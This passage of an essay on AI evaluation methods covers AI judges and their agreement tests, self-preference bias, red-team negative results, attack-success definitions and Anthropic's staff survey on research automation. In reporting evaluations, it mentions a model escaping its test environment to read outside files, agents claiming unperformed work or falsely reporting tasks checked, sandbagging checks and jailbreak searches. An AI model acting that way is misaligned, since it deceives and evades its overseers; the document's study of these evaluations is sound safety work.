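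Nobody had to judge whether an experiment was a good idea, because wasteful experiments used up hours and useful ones raised the score. But people chose the eight problems and decided that they resembled research at leading AI companies. That choice matters because a model's multipliers on different problems often differed by factors of ten or more. The problems also have quick, reliable scores, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This result is not conclusive, because four problems are few and the experts still had the scores.

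Some questions about the experiments, including how original the submissions were, had no measurement to answer them. To assess originality, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI judge search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final entries. The judge put none of them in the top category, which was for entries containing a component that had not existed before. None of the experts' entries reached that category either.

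### Why results and researchers' opinions can rank AI differently

On *TASTE*, the benchmark built from AI safety researchers' preferences between project proposals, Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, whereas Baig and colleagues estimate 77% for people. By contrast, the *TasteVal* result gives no sign of a large human lead. The slightly later Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, though with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 3.81, it may have been less efficient than the experts.

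A test scored by agreement with researchers penalises a model for being right when they are wrong. Suppose the researchers preferred the better project in 70% of pairs. A model that always recognised the better project would score 70%. People would score higher, at an estimated 77%, because they share many of each other's mistaken preferences. A test scored by results would rank the model first.

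The two benchmarks also test different skills. In *TASTE*, the judge reads two proposals and chooses one without seeing any results. In *TasteVal*, the Researcher has a fixed problem and can recover from a poor first idea by studying its result. A model might be good at this and bad at choosing which problem to work on, a skill that Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge they did not measure. As Baig and colleagues point out, tests of taste are easier to build around clear measurements than around human preferences, but taste in research with easily verified results may differ from taste in research without them. Nobody has carried out the projects that *TASTE* compares, so its reliance on opinion is not a reason to dismiss it.

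*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) offers a general way to handle such differences. It treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument and writes its use as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*, meaning that a measurement *M*, together with assumptions *A*, supports an inference *I*. Inferring how a model would do on more cases of the same kind requires only relatively weak assumptions, such as that the test cases are a fair sample and that the model has not trained on them. A broader inference needs stronger assumptions. To conclude from *TasteVal* that AI models have better research taste than experts, one would have to assume that the eight problems represent research in general and that choosing problems is not an important part of taste. The second assumption looks false, so the inference should be narrower.

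### How evaluators test an AI judge

Most AI judges are used where there is no proof to check and no result to measure, so evaluators compare the AI judges' verdicts with people's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) makes this comparison a formal test of whether an AI judge can replace human ones. The test requires at least three human judges, and 50 to 100 outputs are usually enough.

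1. Set one person aside, for example clinician A.
2. For each output, see how well A's verdict matches those of the remaining people, and how well the AI judge's verdict matches them.
3. Count the outputs on which the AI judge did at least as well as A, and those on which A did at least as well as the AI judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the AI judge's share is significantly higher than A's share minus an allowance, *ε*, which represents the savings from not having to hire people.
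5. Repeat this with each of the others set aside. After a correction for making several comparisons, the AI judge passes if it wins at least half of them.

Suppose that, on 100 chatbot replies, the AI judge matches the other clinicians better than clinician A does on 15, A matches them better on 20, and the two tie on 65. The AI judge then does at least as well as A on 80 replies, and A does at least as well as the AI judge on 85. With an allowance of 0.2, which Calderon and colleagues recommend when the people are experts, the AI judge wins this comparison comfortably, even though it did slightly worse. With an allowance of 0.1 it would not win, because these figures could easily arise by chance even if the true gap were more than ten points.

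Calderon and colleagues recommend the larger allowance for experts, because they are expensive and usually reliable, and 0.1 for casual online workers. An AI judge can therefore fall further behind a clinician than behind an online worker and still pass. This is a reasonable way to balance cost against quality, but someone who hears that an AI judge "passed" might think it had matched the experts.

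In their experiments with six models from 2024, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets, given suitable instructions. Success depended heavily on what the models had to judge. One dataset contained AI replies to queer teenagers who wanted emotional support. All six models could replace people in rating how sensitive the replies were, but none could replace them on four of the other nine criteria, which tended to need more emotional understanding or knowledge of context.

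A pass can also be weak evidence that an AI judges well. People gave the top score for factual consistency to 89% of the summaries in one machine-written set. Mistral, a small model, passed on this criterion because it also gave the top score most of the time. Its scores across all the criteria had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, and it probably could not have picked out the inconsistent summaries.

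The test requires the same people to judge all the outputs, or at least a large share of them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly draws a few human verdicts on each output, replaces one with the AI judge's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The AI judge passes if disagreement, defined as 1 − alpha, rises by no more than about a tenth. For example, if people's alpha is 0.77, their disagreement is 0.23, and alpha may fall to about 0.75. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with standard instructions, and in 95 with the best instructions for each model.

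Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when the human raters' alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement for an AI judge to preserve. The three psychiatrists who scored replies to imaginary patients had an overall alpha of 0.15, so passing a test against that panel would not be useful, however good the AI judge's clinical judgement was.

### Why matching people is not an independent check

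Calderon and colleagues prove that, by their measure, the best possible AI judge for verdicts in categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe", always gives the majority's verdict. If clinician A voted with the majority, this judge gives the same verdict as A, so the two match the other clinicians equally well. If A did not, at least as many of the other clinicians gave the majority's verdict as gave A's, so the judge matches them at least as well as A does. For numerical scores, the best possible AI judge gives the average.

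An AI judge tested against a human panel gets a perfect score by reproducing the panel's collective opinion, including its errors. If most clinicians call a dangerous reply safe because it sounds warm, an AI judge loses marks for calling it dangerous. An AI system tested against the Greenwich schoolboys would have had to draw the same canals they drew by mistake. The test is still useful for deciding whether an AI judge can do a panel's work, but it provides no new evidence that the panel is right.

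Simulations by Calderon and colleagues seem to suggest otherwise. They used invented outputs with known correct labels, and AI judges that were more accurate than the simulated people did better on the test. But each simulated person gave the correct label most of the time and otherwise picked one at random, independently of the others, so the majority was usually right. The simulations do not show what happens when everybody makes the same mistake.

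The same limit applies to VERA-MH, the suicide-safety test for chatbots. Bentley and colleagues found that its AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81 after correcting for chance, slightly higher than the clinicians' 0.77 with one another. This doesn't show that the AI judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus is steadier than any individual's verdicts, and a judge of ordinary skill can agree with it more often than two individuals agree with each other. The AI judge and the clinicians also applied the same rubric, which treats a missing reminder that the user is talking to an AI as a minor failing. If that choice is wrong, both will make the same mistake and still agree.

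Some developers deliberately build AI judges to reproduce expert judgements. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Forum AI, does this. Senior experts explain how they assess AI answers, other experts use the resulting standards to label a set of examples, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces those labels. If experts disagree because of what the company calls "reasonable pluralism", a larger group considers the case and, if necessary, decides it by majority vote. Engineers then adjust the AI judge to treat one answer as correct, even though the company recognises that reasonable experts disagree.

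Once people's labels are fixed, engineers at Forum AI adjust the AI judge to match them and never revise the labels to fit it. People first checked thermometers against their sense of touch, but thermometers could eventually correct that sense because heat expands air whether or not anyone feels warm. An AI judge adjusted to match people's labels has no comparable connection to how dangerous a reply is.

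An AI judge's agreement with people is enough to support a claim about what people think, such as which of two elegies most readers will prefer, but not a claim that a poem is good or a reply is safe.

### AI judges do best where people already agree

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared AI judges with people on easy and hard cases. For its dataset, UPHELD, professional scriptwriters wrote hundreds of conversations, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe, and AI models suggested a next line at each point. Five people rated how similar each suggestion was to the scriptwriter's line in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable thing to say. Average kappa between them was 0.33, and all five agreed on only a quarter of the cases.

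The table shows how often an AI judge gave the answer that was most common among the five people.

| Agreement among the five people | AI judge scoring from 1 to 5 | AI judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Two gave the same answer | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four gave the same answer | 38% | 80% |
| All five gave the same answer | 63% | 93% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because guessing is right more often with two options than with five. The yes-or-no figures may also overstate how accurate the AI judge is. People found most of the models' suggestions reasonable, so a judge could do well by nearly always saying yes. Asking the AI judge to explain its answer mostly made little difference and sometimes made its verdicts less accurate.

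Both columns rise with human agreement. So by this measure, an AI judge is most accurate when one person would probably have been enough, and least accurate when an evaluator most needs help. Subasic and colleagues treat human disagreement as a sign that a case is difficult. Some of these cases probably are difficult, but others may have no right answer. When two people out of five agree on an answer, a 34% match with them is weak evidence that the AI judge is wrong.

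Subasic and colleagues also trained simple statistical models to predict people's ratings from several automatic measures. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings of content on UPHELD, higher than any single measure. On two other collections of conversations, its correlation was only 0.23 and 0.32, although a different combination of measures kept most of its accuracy. An automatic judge fitted to people's ratings on one collection therefore needs a new test before use on another.

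### An AI judge for unsolved research problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge where no reference answer exists. Ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One was to find how much noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Each scientist also listed conditions that a successful follow-up must meet. An AI model drafted rubrics from these conditions, and the scientists made 112 corrections to the draft tasks and rubrics. Nine AI agents then carried out the research and wrote 135 papers in total.

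The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, graded every paper four times, and an item counted as met only if at least three of the four gradings agreed. No paper met all the conditions. The judge found a failure of integrity in 114 papers, such as a description that did not match the code, a number that contradicted the records, or a claim of work the agent had not done.

Lee and colleagues say that their rubrics replace the "subjective and hard-to-answer question" of whether a paper is good science with a more manageable one. This replacement is useful for many purposes. Whether a reported number appears in the experiment's log is a matter of fact, and an AI judge can trace hundreds of numbers. But a paper could meet all of the scientists' conditions and still be trivial, or miss one and contain an important discovery that they had not foreseen. Agreement between the AI judge and the scientists about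 the conditions would therefore not show that they agree about the paper's scientific merit.

Requiring a perfect score also makes small grading errors important. If a rubric has 50 items and the judge wrongly fails 2% of them at random, a flawless paper will pass all 50 only about 36% of the time. Such errors probably don't explain why no paper succeeded, because most failures were not marginal. In 128 papers the required files or records were inadequate, and 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Grading errors would matter more once agents could produce nearly perfect papers.

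### Judges that prefer their own work

GPT-6 Astra was also one of the nine agents, and by its own grading it came first. It met 98% of the integrity items, while Claude Opus 5.5, the runner-up, met 90%. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met every integrity item, compared with four of Opus 5.5's. Grading each paper four times reduces random errors, but a judge's bias toward its own style would affect all four gradings.

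Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that an AI judge is an independent check on its own outputs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could pick out their own summaries better than chance. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at this, the better ones also favoured their own summaries more strongly. This suggests the preference depends on recognising the text and not only on its quality.

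A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Agreement with people cannot fully separate this explanation from bias, since people have preferences about style too. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using questions with known answers, including mathematics and programming problems. Strong models were often correct to prefer their own answers. But models still tended to favour their own wrong answers over correct ones, though less so when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

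GPT-6 Astra's lead in *Into the Unknown* could similarly be real, the result of favouritism, or both. Bias would cast more doubt on the ranking than on the main result, because a judge that favoured its own papers would have been more likely to pass one, and it passed none. A person could check the ranking by tracing a random sample of the disputed numbers back to the logs. An AI judge from another company would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but two companies' models may have learned to overlook the same faults.

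### What an AI judge can add

One advantage of an AI judge is repeatability. A clinician who rereads a conversation may remember the earlier verdict, but an evaluator can present the same conversation to an AI judge afresh as often as necessary. This makes it much easier to test whether a warm tone raises safety scores, because the same AI judge can score warm and cold versions of a thousand replies. The result would show how tone affects that judge, and might suggest what to test in people. The evaluator has to keep the same version of the model, though, because an update could change the verdicts even if the replies stay the same.

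An AI judge can also review more conversations than a clinical panel could. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) used one on 48,540 simulated conversations to see whether chatbots helped or harmed users in 809 specific ways. Experts reviewed some of the conversations, and their majority verdict matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of cases (kappa = 0.667). If the same rate held throughout, the experts would disagree with about 8,100 of the AI judge's verdicts.

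Whether that matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose the experts are right and the AI judge errs equally often in both directions for every chatbot. The errors then pull all the chatbots' scores towards 50%. A true difference of 15 percentage points between two chatbots would appear as one of 10, but the better chatbot would still score higher. If the AI judge is instead more lenient towards one company's chatbot, that chatbot can outscore a better one, and adding more conversations will only make the wrong ranking look more precise.

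An AI judge can also be an instrumental check if evaluators have tested it against answers that do not come from opinion. For the integrity items in *Into the Unknown*, evaluators could take papers with accurate numbers, alter some of the numbers and count how many alterations the AI judge catches. The test should include unaltered papers too, because a judge that flagged everything would catch every alteration. If both error rates were known, the judge's verdicts would be evidence about the numbers in similar papers, whether or not any scientist agreed with them. *TasteVal* uses a weaker method, in which an AI judge looks for submissions that broke the rules and people confirm each accusation. This catches false alarms but gives little information about the cheating that the judge missed.

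An evaluator could test VERA-MH's AI judge in the same way by writing conversations in which the user hints at suicide and the chatbot asks about it directly, asks indirectly or never asks. The evaluator would know which conversations lacked the question, so the test would show how reliably the AI judge notices when it is missing. Someone would still have to find out what happens to users to learn how much danger the omission adds.

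## How much can red-team verdicts and safety determinations support?

An evaluator who plants known faults in a set of papers or conversations can count how many a judge catches. Red-teamers search for faults that nobody planted, so when they stop, nobody knows how many they missed. This uncertainty hardly affects a claim to have found a failure, but it greatly weakens a claim that there are none to find.

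### Finding a failure and finding none

When a red-teamer reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, other people can read the conversation and try to reproduce the reply, so they don't have to rely on the red-teamer's skill. They may still disagree about how serious the failure is. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment. (A system card is a developer's account of its tests on a new model.) Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Someone who worries more about models leaving their test environments could rate it higher without disputing what happened.

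When testers report that they found nothing, we learn only the result of their search. In the same card, Anthropic says it has not found evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, where a jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards. Anthropic is careful not to claim that no such jailbreak exists. How well the result supports that stronger claim depends on who searched, for how long, and what they tried.

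If testers make 300 independent attempts of one kind and all of them fail, attempts of that kind could still succeed up to 1% of the time. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would go undetected in such a test about 74% of the time, but someone who made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The 1% limit applies only to attempts like those the testers made, not to approaches they didn't think of.

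Tests for dangerous abilities have the same asymmetry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about eight hours to make the code 200 times faster and about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. The model's best result was 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Testers who had tried only the standard scaffold would have reported that the model fell just short of the eight-hour mark, when it could pass the 40-hour mark.

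Testers can make a negative result more informative by reporting how hard they looked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says that the company's monitoring found no case of the model deliberately underperforming, but that staff had used the model too little for this to mean much. Somebody could also measure the testers' skill by giving them a model with a weakness they don't know about, much as a few LIGO members added a false signal to their colleagues' data.

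### What counts as a successful attack

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeeded. This number can change greatly with the definition of success, as two of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show. Those tests measure whether a model can attack software, not whether people can get past the model's safeguards, but their results also depend on how success is defined.

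In the first test, a model tries to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. It gets full marks for a working attack and half marks for partial control of the program. Each model makes 250 attempts.

| Model | Counting only full marks | Counting half marks too |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |

Mythos 5 is 36 percentage points ahead by the strict definition and less than three points ahead by the lenient one.

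In the second test, which covers 228 open-source projects, the definition of success can change which model ranks higher. Mythos 5.1 reached the top grade on 17 targets and Opus 5 on four, but Opus 5 scored above zero in slightly more trials (79.4% against 78.7%). Sonnet 5's success rate was 54.5% by the lenient definition but zero by the strict one, because it never reached the top grade.

Which definition is better depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether criminals could use a model unaided needs to know about complete attacks, while someone who wants early warning should count partial ones too. Evaluators can serve both by publishing how often each grade occurred, as they can with fingerprint examiners' inconclusive answers.

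The number of attempts also matters. When testing Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity challenges, Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. If a single attempt has a 5% chance of working and attempts are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 will work. Both figures are correct, but 5% is the success rate for an attacker who gets one attempt, and 79% is the rate for one who gets 30.

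Scoring an attack also means deciding whether it succeeded in the right way. On ExploitGym, a public benchmark, a model gets no credit for breaking into a program through a different flaw from the one it was given, though a defender would want to know about those break-ins too. An AI judge decides whether the model used the given flaw, and in Anthropic's runs the judge was the same model as the one under test.

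Conversations are harder to score, because no program can settle whether a reply would help someone do harm. Suppose red-teamers hold 100 conversations with a chatbot. It fails to refuse in 40 of them, gives relevant details in 15, and gives details that a specialist thinks would be useful to a criminal in 3. The red-teamers could report a success rate of 40%, 15% or 3%. Someone without expertise could check the 40% figure, but the 3% figure, which is closest to what people want to know, depends on the specialist's judgement.

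### A survey of sixteen people

Developers also have to decide, from many such results, whether a model is safe enough to release. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually well documented. The company's safety policy sets thresholds at which it must do more to show that a model is safe. In February 2026, one threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. The fear was that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress faster than methods for assessing and reducing risk could keep up.

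Anthropic had built research tasks that a model below this threshold should fail, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them for the results to be useful. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven chose the lowest answer on the form, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought replacement was likely with such improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

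Anthropic then contacted these five people. It explained that several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help, or said it had barely sped up their own work. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could meet the threshold.

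The company had other reasons for its conclusion. Staff said that the model lacked "taste", had trouble revising its plans, and lost track of large bodies of code. Anthropic had also found many real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It admitted that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it prepared the kind of sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. Doing so reduced the harm a mistaken verdict could do without making the verdict more likely to be right.

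### METR's review

Anthropic set out its wider argument in a Risk Report the same month. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research because the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for research in other fields, such as weapons development, and so concluded that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field was "very low".

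METR examined this argument at Anthropic's invitation, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone.

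One of its main objections was to the answer scale. Someone who gave the model a 1% chance of becoming a replacement and someone who gave it a 45% chance would both have ticked "unlikely". Fifteen such answers could therefore mean that almost nobody expected it to happen, or that most people thought it nearly as likely as not.

Based on its randomised trials of developers' productivity, METR also doubted that staff can judge accurately how AI affects their work. It pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for instance by doing all the engineering and analysis while people chose the direction. It also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

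METR treated several other faults as minor. Staff learned from the survey's title and opening sentence that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level. The heading above the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could encourage lower estimates. It worried that the follow-up messages could do the same, because staff might feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form, but it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

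Even if nobody felt any pressure, the follow-ups could lower the number of yes answers but never raise it, because Anthropic looked for mistakes only among the five people who said yes. If one person in five misread the question, whichever way they answered, we would expect one mistake among those five and about two among the eleven who said no.

One of the five never gave a direct answer. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this as a no. Anthropic said the person "was clearly answering something different", but that is not a reason to report that they disagreed. The accurate result was that 15 people said "unlikely" after the follow-ups and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error in a revised report.

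METR's agreement relied on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that anyone had automated a dangerous field of research. This absence is also a "found none" result, but a fairly strong one, because very many people had used the model and many of them had an interest in announcing such a success. It does not rule out that a company succeeded and kept it secret. Anthropic also did not have this evidence in February, when it had to decide whether to release the model.

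### What Anthropic did with later models

In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. This time Anthropic left the answers as they were, though it said it expected the numbers to fall if it discussed them with the staff. The share who said yes was about the same as it had originally been for Opus 4.6, although the new model was more capable. With so few people, this may be chance, but staff may also expect more of an entry-level researcher as models improve.

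The survey was no longer the main evidence. Anthropic had also changed the threshold. A model now crossed it by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, roughly to the point of fitting two years of progress into one. The second condition covers the case that METR thought the February argument had missed. Anthropic described its verdict on the first condition as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching their work. The company conceded that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

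In June, Anthropic again gave its own daily use of the model as the main reason for its verdict on Claude Mythos 5. It supported this with failures from a sample of 886 uses. The model had stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of those uses, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. These counts are more informative than a few chosen examples because they show how common each fault was. But Anthropic gave no comparable counts for human researchers, and it published only some of its measures of how far AI was accelerating its work. It carried the verdict over to the weaker Sonnet 5 without a new survey. In July it gave the same two grounds for Claude Opus 5, that the model could not replace staff and had not dramatically accelerated progress.

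By September Anthropic also had a test with known answers, called CoBench. The model receives the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. An AI judge compares its answer with the cause the engineers found. Anthropic had said in August that a model able to replace its researchers should score at least 85%, and it reported that Mythos 5.1 scored less. CoBench is better evidence than a survey because the cause the engineers found does not depend on anyone's opinion of the model, but finding the cause of a fault is only part of a researcher's job.

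The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card for Mythos 5.2 after the model's release in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he disputes one of the more recent verdicts, Anthropic's on automated research, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

### Which faults could better methods cure?

Most of the faults in the Opus 4.6 survey have straightforward remedies, but two do not.

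| Weakness of the survey | Possible remedy | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered everything from 0% to 50% | Ask for a percentage | Yes |
| The wording suggested an expected answer | Neutral wording | Yes |
| Only people who said yes got follow-up questions | Ask everyone the same follow-up questions | Yes |
| Only 16 people answered | Ask more people | Yes, for chance variation; no, for shared mistakes |
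| All of them worked for the developer | Add outside experts with the same access | Mostly |
| The tools that the model might use in three months did not exist | Build them and test the model | Only if the test succeeds |
| Somebody had to decide how much risk is acceptable | Say who decided and why | No |

A larger sample would reduce sampling error but not a bias that all the employees share. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks that a model can do a job, up to about 17% of their colleagues might still think so. Asking more people would narrow that range, but if everyone underestimates what a better scaffold could do, surveying the entire staff would still produce an underestimate.

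Choosing whom to ask is also difficult. Anthropic included people who were not heavy users of the model, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who have hardly used a model may not know what it can do. An evaluator could report the two groups' answers separately.

The forecast itself is harder to improve. Anthropic could have asked engineers to spend three months building better tools, then given the model an entry-level researcher's job. If the model had done the job well, that would have proved it could. If it had failed, other engineers might still have succeeded with other tools, so this method can't prove that a model is unable to do the job. A developer who wants to release the model now can't wait for the result anyway.

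"Very low" is a mixed claim, like "unsafe", because it combines a forecast with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no forecast can settle. Even if everyone agreed that a model had a 2% chance of crossing the threshold, the company that profits from releasing it and the people who would suffer in a catastrophe might disagree about whether 2% was low enough.

### Outside review

METR found a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a no, and its criticism led to expected corrections. That is a good argument for outside review. METR also had reason to be thorough, because its reputation depends on its evaluations. But it relied on Anthropic for most of the unpublished evidence, and it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

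Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the whole review. If developers vetoed the reviews they disliked, the published ones would make their safety cases look better than they are. This danger was smaller here because Anthropic let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice, and because METR published its criticism without redactions. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove sensitive details but not block publication.

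METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, on three tasks over ten business days. The model did better than public models overall but was below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgement. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. However, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and said it was not verifying whether the model met any threshold in the company's policy. METR's conclusion supports Anthropic's verdict but is not a fully independent determination.

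Outside review also has to happen. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request a review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should next time.

### Thresholds fixed beforehand

If a developer sets a threshold before seeing the results, an unwelcome result is harder to explain away. Anthropic had no such threshold for the staff survey. It expected only that a model capable of replacing researchers would get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of the company. If it had announced in advance that, say, half the answers had to be yes, the original five yes answers out of 16 would have fallen short, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to contact anyone afterwards.

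Most of Anthropic's automated tests had thresholds. A score below the threshold was meant to show that a model lacked an ability, while a higher score would only call for closer scrutiny. On one set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 against a threshold of 0.6, so the test could no longer rule out the ability. The verdict then depended on staff opinion, which had no threshold.

Developers can also change a threshold. In one biology trial, people wrote laboratory protocols with a model's help, and experts counted up to 18 critical mistakes in each. Anthropic had originally said that an average below 4.5 would be an important sign of increasing ability. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulty of real laboratory work. The group using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 mistakes, which is above both thresholds. An earlier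 group, using Claude Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6, which is close to the old threshold but far from the new one. A developer may have good reasons for such a change, and readers can judge its effect if the developer reports the result under both thresholds, as is possible here.

### Scored forecasts

METR recommended letting staff answer with any percentage. Evaluators could go further and score the forecasts once the outcome is known. A common method, the Brier score, is

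score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that one engineer gives a model a 5% chance of finishing a certain project unaided by June and another gives it 45%. On Anthropic's form they would have given the same answer. If the model fails, they score 0.0025 and 0.2025. If it succeeds, they score 0.9025 and 0.3025.

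One outcome shows little about a forecaster, since an event sensibly forecast at 5% will still happen about one time in 20. After several dozen questions, evaluators could see whose percentages to trust and whether a whole team tends to guess too low. This form of calibration against known answers works for questions that will eventually be answered, such as whether a model completes a given project, but not for the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has observed. A good record on the first kind of question is some reason to trust a person's views on the second, but the two may require different knowledge.

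### Trials in place of impressions

Asking people how much a model helps them is quick, but their answers may be far from the truth. Staff who used Mythos Preview reported an average productivity gain of about four times. METR suspected this was too high, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also doubted it. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence best guess of about 1.55 times. Neither figure comes from a direct measurement. In a randomised trial, a company could assign tasks by lottery to be done with or without the model and compare how long they took. The lottery matters because people otherwise tend to use a model for the tasks that suit it.

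Anthropic ran a controlled trial of this general kind in biology with Opus 4.6. It split 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology into two groups, one with the model and the other with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological procedures, which several experts then graded. Anthropic had decided in advance to look for a significant difference between the groups and for at least some fully successful reports. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the experts judged no report both highly creative and likely to succeed.

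The comparison group makes this much better evidence of how far the model helps than the participants' impressions would have been. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned people to the groups at random, and with so few participants, chance differences in ability could have affected the result. Anthropic also found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, but such a small trial is weak evidence that they help equally. The scores also still depended on experts' judgements of quality.

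Comparisons between trials need the same care. In the trial of laboratory protocols, the time allowed differed from one model to the next.

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

People with more time did better on both measures, whichever model they used, so time alone might explain the differences. As Anthropic acknowledges, the table doesn't establish that Opus 4.5 was more helpful than its successor.

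A trial measures how much a model helps with the tools available at the time, so it can't directly settle the staff survey's question, which was about tools nobody had built yet. But a company could record its employees' forecasts, repeat the trial three months later with the new tools, and use the results to judge how far to trust their next forecasts.

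## What can still be claimed when competent judges disagree?

Trials and scored forecasts can settle what a model does, but competent judges may still disagree about whether that behaviour is acceptable. Evaluators usually take the majority's verdict and discard the rest. Over the past decade or so, a growing number of researchers have objected that the discarded verdicts contain information, and have proposed other ways to report a divided panel's views.

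### Disagreement as information

Developers of language software traditionally gave every example in a dataset one "gold" label and treated disagreement as noise. The computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticized this practice in papers from 2013 and 2015. According to Khurana and colleagues, Aroyo and Welty traced disagreement to the instructions, the example and the judge. If ten people split evenly over whether a remark is an insult, the split suggests that at least one of these needs a closer look. In 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), they found that this disagreement persists as researchers collect more verdicts, and that noise alone cannot explain it.

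In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of acting on this idea. Weak perspectivists collect many verdicts but combine them into one label, while strong perspectivists keep all the verdicts when they train and test a model. Basile and colleagues recommend the approach for medicine too, and mention pathologists whose agreement on ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of only 0.25. Such disagreement is informative, but it may show only that the slides are hard to read, not that several readings are correct.

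Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the more neutral term "human label variation" because "disagreement" can suggest that somebody is wrong. The idea has since become common, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) calls it "now established" for subjective tasks.

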